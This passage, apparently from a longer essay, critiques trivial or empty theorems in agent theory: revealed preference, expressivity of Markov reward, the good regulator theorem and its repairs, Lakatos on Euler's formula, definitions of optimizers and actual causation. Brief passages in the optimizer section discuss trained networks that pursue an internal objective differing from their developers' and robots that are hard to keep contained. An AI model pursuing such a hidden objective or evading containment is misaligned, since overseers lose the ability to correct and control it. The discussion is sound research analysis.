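On the second day she again spent 5, and (1, 2) would have cost 4. The same reasoning gives u(2, 1) > u(1, 2), a contradiction. No utility function that increases with the quantity of each good can rationalize both purchases.

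Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle to fitting a utility function to a consumer's purchases. A bundle is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. According to the survey by Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), the purchases fit a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. So the theorem passes the check, and it also identifies every set of purchases that no such function fits.

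Afriat's index measures how far a consumer's purchases depart from utility maximization. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret it as a measure of waste, meaning that she spends more than she needs to reach the same utility. In the example the index is 0.8. The two purchases fit a consumer with u(x, y) = min(x + 2y, 2x + y), who gets a utility of 4 from either bundle but could have reached it with four-fifths of the money.

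A test of utility maximization can easily become one that every shopper passes. If utility may depend on the date as well as the bundle, the economist can set each day's utility equal to the bundle's cost at that day's prices, which makes every way of spending the whole income optimal. Even without that change, if prices stay the same and the shopper is richer on the second day, the second bundle was unaffordable on the first, so no cycle can arise and any two purchases pass. Afriat's theorem also implies that whenever some continuous, increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one fits too. Concavity is the usual way to represent diminishing returns, so an economist who fits a concave function to such a list learns nothing about whether the shopper's returns diminish.

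### Tasks that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by reward, usually requires the reward to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. This requirement rules out almost nothing for a single policy. Any policy that chooses its action from the current state alone is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it would choose and 0 for any other. This reward is the trivial utility function again, applied at each step.

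Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, got a substantive result by setting a stronger requirement. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of the paths Bob might take. For each kind of task, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

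A robot that goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall illustrates the reason. In each room it can whistle or keep silent, and Alice wants it to whistle in exactly one room, either one. Let k₁ and k₀ be what whistling and silence in the kitchen contribute to its total reward, and h₁ and h₀ the same for the hall. The acceptable policies earn k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁, and the unacceptable ones earn k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀. Both pairs add up to k₁ + k₀ + h₁ + h₀, so whatever the rewards, the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Whether the robot should whistle in one room depends on what it does in the other, and a reward that depends on each room separately cannot capture that.

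Some similar tasks are easier. If Alice wants whistling in at most one room, she can give 1 for silence and 0 for whistling in each room. Silence in both rooms earns 2, whistling in one earns 1, and whistling in both earns 0, so every acceptable policy earns more than the unacceptable one. She fails only if she also requires the three acceptable policies to earn the same.

Abel and colleagues' simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Suppose that moves can slip, so that the agent might end up on any square under any policy. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal on every square, and so is any zigzag made of them, which the task forbids. A less interesting case is a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can express this preference, because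 the two policies always earn the same, but one might reasonably say that the person setting the task shouldn't care.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every configuration, reward could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a task or establishes that none exists, so Alice can run the emptiness check on her own case.

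The limits depend on what counts as a state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that Abel and colleagues' result concerns rewards defined on the environment's own states. If the robot's state also records whether it whistled in the last room, a reward for doing the opposite expresses Alice's task. But if the state records the whole history, the function U becomes possible again. Replacing the single reward number with several has a similar effect, because *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterized by some reward of this kind. This helps Alice express her task, but we learn nothing about Bob from the fact that such a reward exists.

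### Bookkeeping and discovery

A representation that exists for everything can still be useful. Every whole number has a binary expansion, so nobody learns anything about 37 from the fact that it has one. But the expansion, 100101, shows that 37 is odd, and a computer can do arithmetic with it. Similarly, an engineer who turns a desired policy into a reward can use that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Abel and colleagues did this on a small grid containing a goal and a fire. With a reward built from two very cautious policies, the learner quickly found one of them, whereas the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. They expected the quick success because they had already built their knowledge of the right policies into the reward.

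It is a mistake to build knowledge of a system's behavior into a model and then present that knowledge as a finding. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine programmed to shoot a laser at anything that looks blue. People who watch it say that it wants to minimize blue, and when its response to a hologram contradicts this, they can add an exception for holograms. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve. With enough exceptions, a utility function will fit whatever the machine does, so the fit is no evidence that the machine is minimizing anything.

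Ada's three numbers, together with the chance of rain, determine her choice in all ten histories. They also imply that on a clear morning she will take her umbrella if a forecast puts the chance of rain above one in five, and her behavior could prove that wrong. The function U for the same policy only returns the ten choices it was given and predicts nothing about an eleventh. Anyone judging a utility function should therefore ask what it predicts in a new case, preferably in a changed environment. Even a real goal may do badly there if the theorist has written it as a Markov reward, since Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments although no single reward expresses it in all of them.

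## The good regulator theorem: an empty result and its repairs

It is natural to think that anything that controls its surroundings well must have some model of them. People who want a proof of this often cite a cybernetics paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which has more than 1,700 citations. Conant and Ashby drew large conclusions from their theorem. They argued that an engineer planning to control the traffic around an airport need not worry that building a model first might waste time, and that neurologists need not ask whether the brain models its environment, because it must.

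### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns three variables. S is a disturbance, such as the weather, which occurs with fixed probabilities. R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which R and S together determine. The regulator sees S and then picks an action, perhaps at random. It is successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by the entropy

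H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

This is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose that cold, mild and hot weather are equally likely, and that the outcome is the temperature of a room:

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

Only 20° appears in every row, so the one way to bring the entropy to 0 is to heat in cold weather, do nothing in mild weather and cool in hot weather.

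The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that in some weather a best regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another.
2. Make it choose the outcome that is more common overall a little more often, and the other a little less. (If they are equally common, either will do.) Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers the entropy.
3. The regulator was therefore not a best one after all. So in each kind of weather, all the actions a best regulator ever takes lead to a single outcome.
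4. If several actions lead to that outcome, pick one of them and always use it. The outcomes don't change, and the regulator now has one fixed action for each kind of weather.

For instance, if a regulator tosses a coin on mild days to choose between heating and doing nothing, and is otherwise perfect, the temperature is 20° five times in six and 30° once in six. The entropy is then 0.65 bits, and it drops to 0 if the regulator always does nothing on mild days.

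The proof establishes that the simplest of the best regulators are deterministic functions of S. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They acknowledge that regulators that choose at random between equivalent actions may do just as well, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex.

Now suppose that the room has good shutters:

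| Weather | Close shutters | Open shutters |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° |
| Mild | 20° | 20° |
| Hot | 20° | 30° |

A regulator that always closes the shutters does as well as any other, and it counts as a model because its action is a deterministic, though constant, function of the weather. Yet its actions carry no information about the weather, whereas the heating and cooling in the first room carry log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits, enough to tell whether it is cold, mild or hot.

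The check for empty results reveals a further problem. If the regulator for the first room is wired backwards, so that it cools in cold weather and heats in hot weather, the room swings between 0° and 40°, but the regulator's action is still a function of the weather. Every regulator with a fixed rule is a "model" in this sense, however badly it regulates. The theorem does exclude randomness that spoils the outcome or serves no purpose, but that isn't what people usually mean when they ask whether the brain models its environment.

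Conant and Ashby came close to seeing the difficulty. Looking for a definition of "model", they considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, subway maps and toy sailing boats, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They even conceded that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. But they thought the case they had picked out was special enough to be worth stating.

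### What the critics found

The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck reading the paper. He complained that it used basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated its hypotheses and conclusion, and he ended up proving his own guess at what the theorem was meant to be. Wentworth worked out the argument and thought the title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematical paper. One of his objections is that the proof gives the regulator S as an input. A regulator that copies its input to its output would then qualify as a model, though it has reconstructed nothing. Conant and Ashby had begun with a diagram in which the regulator gets its information about the disturbance separately, so it would at least have had something to work out. An ordinary thermostat doesn't even fit the proof's setup, because it responds to the room's temperature, which is the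 outcome, and has no access to the weather.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. If the first table had a fourth action, a furnace that brings the room to 45° in any weather, running it all year would give an entropy of 0. By this measure, that regulator would be as good as the one that keeps the room at 20°, and it doesn't respond to the weather. Conant and Ashby started with a set of good outcomes, but replaced it with entropy because entropy also applies to outcomes that one can classify but not measure.

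In reinforcement learning, model-based methods learn to predict what actions will lead to, while model-free methods learn only which actions work. According to the blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021), a model in Conant and Ashby's sense is not much different from what a model-free method already learns. So the theorem can't settle the dispute among engineers over whether an agent needs a model that predicts what its actions will lead to.

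### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth rebuilt the theorem in two stages. He first gave the regulator some data X instead of S, and had it maximize expected utility. If two sets of data give the same probabilities for S, they pose the same decision problem, and a regulator gains nothing by treating them differently. So every best regulator without pointless variation behaves as if it worked out the probabilities of S from X and then chose using only those probabilities. But this still describes only behavior, so a table listing an action for every possible X could satisfy it.

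He then gave the regulator a memory. It sees X, stores something, loses access to X, and only then receives a second piece of data, Y, which determines what problem it has to solve. Suppose a forecaster reads her instruments in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who must answer one question in the afternoon using only the note. If the question is always whether Ada should take her umbrella, the note need only say "yes" or "no", since with the numbers given earlier she should take it when the chance of rain is above one in five. But suppose the question may be whether to accept a bet on rain, and the odds could be anything. For any two chances of rain, say 0.3 and 0.4, there are odds at which the colleague should accept the bet in one case and refuse it in the other, so the forecaster must leave different notes. If she also stores no more than she needs, she leaves the same note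 whenever her readings imply the same chance of rain, so her notes correspond one to one with the possible chances of rain.

This is much closer to what people mean by a model, because of the assumptions Wentworth added. The questions must be varied enough to separate any two probability distributions, the answers must be the best possible, and the memory must hold as little as it can. These conditions exclude the regulator with the shutters, which can store nothing because its one question always has the same answer. They also exclude a clerk who keeps every reading in a drawer, because he stores too much. Without the condition on memory, the theorem would imply only that one can work out the chance of rain from what the regulator stored, which is also true of the drawer.

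Real systems seldom meet these conditions exactly. A trained neural network doesn't give the best possible answers, and it may store more than it needs. The argument still gives some guidance when there are only a few questions. If the bets come at three possible odds, with break-even chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the note needs four versions, one for each range of probability between these cutoffs and at either end. So one would expect a system's memory to preserve the distinctions that help with its tasks, and an experimenter could look for them.

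The theorem does not specify the form of the memory. The forecaster could arbitrarily write "17" for one chance of rain and "4" for another, and a reader would need her codebook to interpret them. One commenter therefore objected that the regulator as a whole encodes the probabilities, not the memory alone. Wentworth called the result a side project and said he cared more about when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system.

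### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behavior in simulations and robots, have many examples of machines that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept these examples but prove that every good regulator has a model under a different notion of model.

In Virgo and colleagues' setup, an agent's internal state determines its action, and its next state depends on its present state and its sensor readings. An observer chooses a "good set" of combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combinations, called a regulating set, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then say that an agent in state x "believes" that the environment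 is in one of the states paired with x in the regulating set.

For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21° and on again at 19°. Its regulating set contains "on" with 19° and 20°, and "off" with 20° and 21°. So when the heater is on, the observer takes the thermostat to believe that the room is at 19° or 20°. After a step of heating, the room must be at 20° or 21°. If the sensor doesn't report 21°, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 20°. The thermostat stays on, so the observer again attributes to it the belief "19° or 20°", which is vaguer but still true. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. Their main theorem is that an agent keeps its environment in the good set if and only if it has beliefs of this kind, updates them consistently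 and always believes that its goal is satisfied.

They use a doorstop as a counterexample to any grand reading of their result. It has one state, so its only belief is that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, and that belief never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with every clue. They say that their result gives engineers no reason to build a model first, and that taking the doorstop's beliefs seriously may be a bad idea.

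This does not support the claim that regulation requires a model, because the beliefs are just the regulating set sorted by the agent's state, as Virgo and colleagues themselves say. The definition alone also excludes no system. No system ever leaves the set of all combinations, so if the observer counts every combination as good, every system is a good regulator that believes anything is possible. The theorem becomes informative only after somebody has fixed a demanding goal and found that the agent's beliefs vary with its state, as the thermostat's do a little and the detective's a great deal. Virgo and colleagues think much more remains to be said about such differences. They regard the model as partly the observer's choice, which raises questions about agency well beyond regulators.

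### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as a set of estimates, with bounded error, of the environment's transition probabilities. These are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues reject a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

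The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. A goal may be to reach a certain state now, next or eventually, to achieve several such goals in order, or to achieve any one of several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem covers deterministic agents that satisfy a regret bound: for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

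To recover a transition probability, the experimenter offers the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with a probability p unknown to the experimenter. The robot must first turn left or right, then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it turns left and the door opens at most r times, or if it turns right and the door opens more than r times. The turn doesn't affect the door, so a perfect robot chooses the turn more likely to succeed. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so the robot turns right when r = 2. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so it turns left when r = 3. From these two turns alone, the experimenter can infer that p is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With a hundred pushes, the same method would place p between about 0.296 and 0.306.

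An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but not by much. Writing P for the true probability and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.033 at depth 501. For rare events, the bound is large relative to their probability, so an agent can satisfy it without having learned much about them.

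Unlike Conant and Ashby, Richens and colleagues also prove that their conclusion fails for some agents. A myopic agent, which is optimal for goals that concern only the next step, needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely, so no procedure can extract even a rough transition probability from its behavior. Richens and colleagues also tried their method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it violated the regret bound and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. Even so, the average error of the recovered model shrank as the agent learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

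The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that agents don't randomize. Suppose the robot turns left or right at random and then pushes the door ten times. Exactly one of the two conditions will hold, so it succeeds half the time, whatever p is. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so the robot gets at least half of it on every such goal, even though its choices carry no information about the door. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomize, but needs δ below one half. Richens and colleagues had concluded that even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals, but that holds only for agents that don't randomize.

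Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals required. An either-or goal with ten pushes combines 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, but he needs only goals that combine two. He also extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, where it may be impossible to recover the transition probabilities. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment restarts from time to time and instead recover a model of what the agent will observe.

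A more basic criticism is that the goals are odd. Few agents have reason to care whether a door opens more than three times in ten. An essay on how much information an optimal policy contains about its environment considers agents that maximize an ordinary reward attached to states. Someone who starts with no idea of the transition probabilities and learns which policy is optimal gains a number of bits equal to the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions that is about 46 bits, while the environment has up to 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at an ordinary task and reveal very little about its environment. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, whose agents are good at a great many goals, but it limits how far their theorem applies to a system that is good at one thing.

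The theorem also does not show that the agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, not that the agent plans with them. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, suggests more than that, and "contain" is a better word than "need". Even "contain" would be misleading if the probabilities were as hard to recover from the policy as an input is from its cryptographic hash, but a short procedure can extract them from a series of the agent's choices.

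### What the word "model" adds

One way to tell a repair from a renaming is to restate each theorem without the word "model" and check whether it is still informative. Conant and Ashby's theorem becomes the claim that a regulator that can see the disturbance does not need to randomize. Virgo and colleagues' becomes the claim that a system stays within bounds exactly when it stays within some part of those bounds. Both are true, but neither would lead an engineer to change a design. Richens and colleagues' theorem is still worth knowing, because it means that one can calculate how an environment behaves from the choices of an agent that is good at enough tasks in it.

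The difference comes from how each result defines a model. Richens and colleagues define a world model by its closeness to the actual transition probabilities, without mentioning success. A highly capable agent could therefore conceivably have lacked one, and it took a proof to rule that out. Virgo and colleagues construct the beliefs from the regulating set, so any successful regulator has them by construction. Wentworth's result falls between the two. He defines what the memory must preserve in terms of probabilities, but he also assumes that the memory discards everything else, and much of his result depends on that assumption.

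An added assumption should also be testable on the systems in question. By this standard, Richens and colleagues' repair is the strongest of the three, because engineers can measure how often an agent achieves its goals, whereas it is hard to establish that a neural network stores the least information it could. But their repair doesn't show whether an AI system is thinking ahead about its overseers, because an agent's policy can encode how likely each action is to succeed even if the agent never considers what would follow.

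## Judging repairs made after a counterexample

The good regulator theorem needed repair because every regulator with a fixed rule satisfied it. More often, a definition needs repair because it misclassifies a single case. Theorists can always rewrite it to fit that case, so anyone judging the repair should ask whether the new version explains anything else.

The classic study of such repairs is the philosopher Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963). In it, an imaginary class argues over a formula about solids, and the footnotes name the mathematicians who held each position.

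### Euler's formula

Take a solid with flat faces and count its vertices V, edges E and faces F. For a cube, V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and Euler noticed that other solids also give 2. In 1811 Cauchy offered a proof:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. One face has gone, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. The cube leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
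2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one vertex, so again the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Within two years Simon Lhuilier had published counterexamples. One was a cube with a cubic hollow inside it, suggested by crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. Another was a square picture frame with mitred corners, which has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, so V − E + F = 0.

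Lakatos's pupil Delta responds to the hollow cube by declaring that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other. Another pupil then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which makes a single surface with V − E + F = 3. Delta replies that in a real polyhedron exactly two faces meet at each edge. When the picture frame appears, he requires that through any point in space there must be a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Lakatos calls this monster-barring, which means narrowing a definition only to exclude a counterexample. A frustrated classmate suggests defining a polyhedron as whatever satisfies V − E + F = 2, which would end the argument and leave nothing to investigate. According to Lakatos's footnotes, the mathematician Richard Baltzer in effect proposed this in 1860.

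Monster-barring can be honest. Başkent's *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes the monsters as objects nobody had in mind when proposing the conjecture, and it's reasonable to say so. But Delta's new clauses have no connection with the proof, so they can exclude the wrong things. His rule about planes came from a real mathematician, Ernest de Jonquières, and Lakatos points out that it also excludes some dented but otherwise ordinary solids for which the formula holds.

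Exception-barring keeps the definition of "polyhedron" and restricts the claim. The cautious version is "all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula", which is true but needlessly narrow, since many solids with dents satisfy it too. A bolder version excludes only the known kinds of counterexample. Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, quote one such version, which restricts the theorem to polyhedra with no cavities, no tunnels and no "multiple structures" such as the joined tetrahedra. A small cube in the middle of one face of a larger cube has none of these, yet it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 instead of 2.

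Lakatos preferred a method he called lemma-incorporation, which finds the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and makes that step a condition of the theorem. The picture frame fails at step 1, because nobody can stretch it flat after cutting out one face. The cube with a smaller cube on top fails at step 2, because the face around the base of the small cube is a ring, and a line drawn from its inner border to its outer one adds an edge without dividing the face in two. The revised theorem is that the formula holds for every polyhedron that has no holes in its faces and can be stretched flat once a face is removed. In *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos 1964), a pupil compares the methods. Monster-barring keeps the sentence "all polyhedra are Eulerian" but quietly changes its meaning, and restricting the theorem to convex polyhedra adds a condition unrelated to the proof, whereas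 lemma-incorporation takes its conditions from the proof alone.

They also explain the wrong totals. Each ring-shaped face lacks one edge that would turn it into an ordinary face, so it raises the total by 1. Each tunnel lowers it by 2. For a solid whose surface is in one piece, with g tunnels and r ring-shaped faces,

V − E + F = 2 − 2g + r.

This gives 3 for the cube with a cube on top and 0 for the mitred frame. It also explains why a frame cut from a single board gives 2, as Euler's formula predicts, despite having a tunnel. The front and back of this frame are each one flat ring, and it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces. The two rings cancel out the tunnel's effect on the total. Neither Delta's definitions nor a list of exceptions would lead anyone to expect this cancellation.

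Lemma-incorporation can still miss something, because nobody can be sure they have found every hidden assumption in a proof. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F is 1 instead of the expected 2. Currie explains that if no stated step of the proof is at fault, there must be a hidden one. For the cylinder, it is the assumption that the flat network stays in one piece, which fails because removing the curved side leaves two separate discs.

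Near the end of the dialogue, another pupil argues that the early mathematicians had made no mistake. They used "polyhedron" to mean convex solids and a few others, and the formula and the proof were correct for those. Their critics had widened the word until it covered frames and rings, which Lakatos calls concept-stretching. In this case the stretching was fruitful, since it helped to start topology. But proofs about the narrow concept did not automatically hold for the wide one.

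### What counts as an optimizer

A definition of "optimizer" has no proof in which to look for a missing condition, but it does have a purpose, and a theorist can ask which part of that purpose the counterexample defeats. The purpose here comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by the AI alignment researcher Daniel Filan. Suppose engineers train a neural network to control something, and without their knowledge the network itself searches for actions that score well on a measure that happened to agree with their reward during training. Filan wants a definition that would let the engineers detect this from the network's code before they run it.

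Filan attacks a common kind of definition, under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle than a missing or randomly shaped cap would, but it isn't optimizing anything. Filan credits the example largely to Abram Demski. He concedes that it doesn't work against the definition proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, which applies only if calling a thing an optimizer is simpler than describing it directly, because it is simpler to call a cap a rigid object of a certain shape. Filan therefore adds the example of his own liver, which is very hard to describe. Without it he could earn no money, so by Yudkowsky's definition his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

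One of Filan's readers suggested that, because the cap and the liver are products of optimizers, the definition should say that a system is "downstream" of an optimizer for the quantity. Filan answered that his liver would then be downstream of an optimizer for his income, which is no better. The revised definition also can't distinguish trained networks that are optimizers from those that aren't, since every trained network is the product of an optimizer.

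The same definition also fails in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a later post of Filan's, uses a device from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined people who could not have done otherwise. Suppose a chess program plays to win, and an equally good program would take over if the first were missing or scrambled. The first program's existence doesn't raise the chance of winning, so by the definition it isn't optimizing for a win. The definition compares the world with and without the system, so it measures how much difference the system makes rather than what the system is doing.

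Filan thought a better definition would have to refer to a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a paper on trained models that themselves optimize, gives a definition of this kind. It counts a system as an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. According to a comment on Filan's post, the bottle cap helped to motivate this definition. The definition excludes the cap and the liver because neither searches through anything, and it includes the chess program whether or not the program has a substitute.

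The change also explains why the distinction matters. If a model has its own objective, that objective may differ from the one its developers selected it for, a danger that Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the paper, discussed with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). The change also leads to a prediction that wasn't needed to deal with bottle caps. Two robots might reach the exit of a building equally well, one by following a stored list of turns and the other by searching a map. If someone locks a door on their route and tells both robots, the robot with the map should find another way out, and the robot with the list should not.

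The condition may also exclude too much. A long enough list could hold the right turns for every combination of locked doors, and a robot using it would be just as hard to keep in the building, even though it never searches. And it's difficult to say what would count as a search or a represented objective inside a trained neural network. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet developed a definition that avoids his counterexamples and lets people tell from a controller's mechanism whether it is an optimizer.

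In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system, rather than looking for a part that does the optimizing. Such a system tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and still does so after a disturbance. His first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce an error. If somebody overwrites the current guess while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

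In the bottle cap case, the configurations with water inside the bottle are both the basin and the target, so the system isn't moving toward a smaller set of configurations. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. This answer follows from the general idea, without a special clause about caps. Flint's account also gives a scale for how strongly a system optimizes. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many positions but stops at a barrier. If a robot is working to get the ball to the bottom, the ball gets past the barrier too, so the system with the robot optimizes more strongly. Flint can also describe a growing tree, which regrows after someone cuts it down, without saying which part of it is in charge.

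Flint's answer about the liver is less satisfying. He says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But Filan wanted to know about one component, the trained network, so this doesn't address the question that made the definition worth having. Flint's idea of retargetability works better. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would make it head for a different target. For example, a tiny change in a robot's memory can send the ball to the top of the valley. A small change to a person's brain might lead him to pursue something other than money, but no small change to his liver would. Flint doesn't use the idea this way, but it distinguishes the brain from the liver without a special clause about livers.

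The definition itself also seems to get some cases wrong. Flint says that billiard balls rolling on a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. But if the target is "all balls at rest", they reach it from any start and after any nudge, and the configurations that meet it are a tiny fraction of all those in which balls may be moving. So the verdict depends on which target the observer picks. Flint's treatment of satellites also shifts. He first says that a satellite in orbit isn't an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push, but later gives it as an example of a system that loops stably through its target states.

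A reviewer of the essay objected that Flint's concept is what mathematicians call an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant because a system pushed to another point in its basin continues from there. He also thought the definition left out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that condition, a theory of dangerous optimizers would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies. Flint's definition is a principled repair of the bottle cap case and extends to trees and computer programs, but it doesn't single out the systems that worried Filan.

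### Three definitions of a cause

The longest chain of repairs in or near agent theory concerns actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define it for a causal model, a list of variables, each with an equation for how the others determine it. Such a model can be drawn as a causal graph. By the simplest test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails in a standard example where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, but the bottle would have shattered even without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it.

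Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition therefore lets one hold other variables fixed, even at values they did not actually have, while asking what would have happened. If one holds fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. To avoid counting too many things as causes, the definition also requires that the outcome still occur when the event happens, the other variables are held fixed as before, and any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. Billy's throw matters only if one supposes that Suzy's rock misses. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if one resets that variable too, while still supposing that Suzy's rock misses, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

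Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case where the safeguard fails. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Now suppose that B fires and C doesn't. Then A's loading decides whether the prisoner dies, so the 2001 definition absurdly counts it as a cause of death. The 2005 version requires the outcome to still occur when we undo any of the suppositions. If we undo only B's firing, neither B nor C fires and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

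This repair fits the case closely, but the case could also have been handled by adding a variable to the model for whether B fires a loaded gun. In fact he didn't, and the old safeguard lets one reset that variable to its actual value. The prisoner then lives, so even the 2001 definition gives the right answer. A judge therefore can't tell from the counterexample alone whether the definition was wrong or the model was too coarse.

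In another difficult case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, although the assassin has decided not to poison it. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote caused the employer's survival, because it would have made the difference if there had been poison. Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold variables fixed only at their actual values. There was no poison, and without poison the employer lives with or without the antidote, so the antidote by itself is not a cause. The reason for this repair is that a cause should make a difference in the actual circumstances. The repair also shortens the definition, because the safeguards become unnecessary, and it still gives the right answers about the rocks and the guns.

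The 2015 definition also has a drawback. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match each start a forest fire, and that either would have been enough. Each was a cause under the 2005 definition, but under the 2015 definition only the two together count as one. Similarly, if a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote caused the victory, but every group of six did. Halpern accepts this and calls each vote part of a cause. But then the antidote is also part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. The equations for the coffee and the fire are identical: the outcome occurs if either of two conditions holds, and both do. Any definition that depends only on the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the antidote exactly like the match.

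That is a stronger objection than another awkward case would be, because it applies to every future revision of the same type. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding information about which circumstances are normal, so that a poisoning counts for less because it is abnormal. Another response is to add a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, which separates the two stories. Both responses add something to the model that the original definition was meant to do without, and neither gives a general test for when a model includes enough.

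### A blanket becomes a boundary

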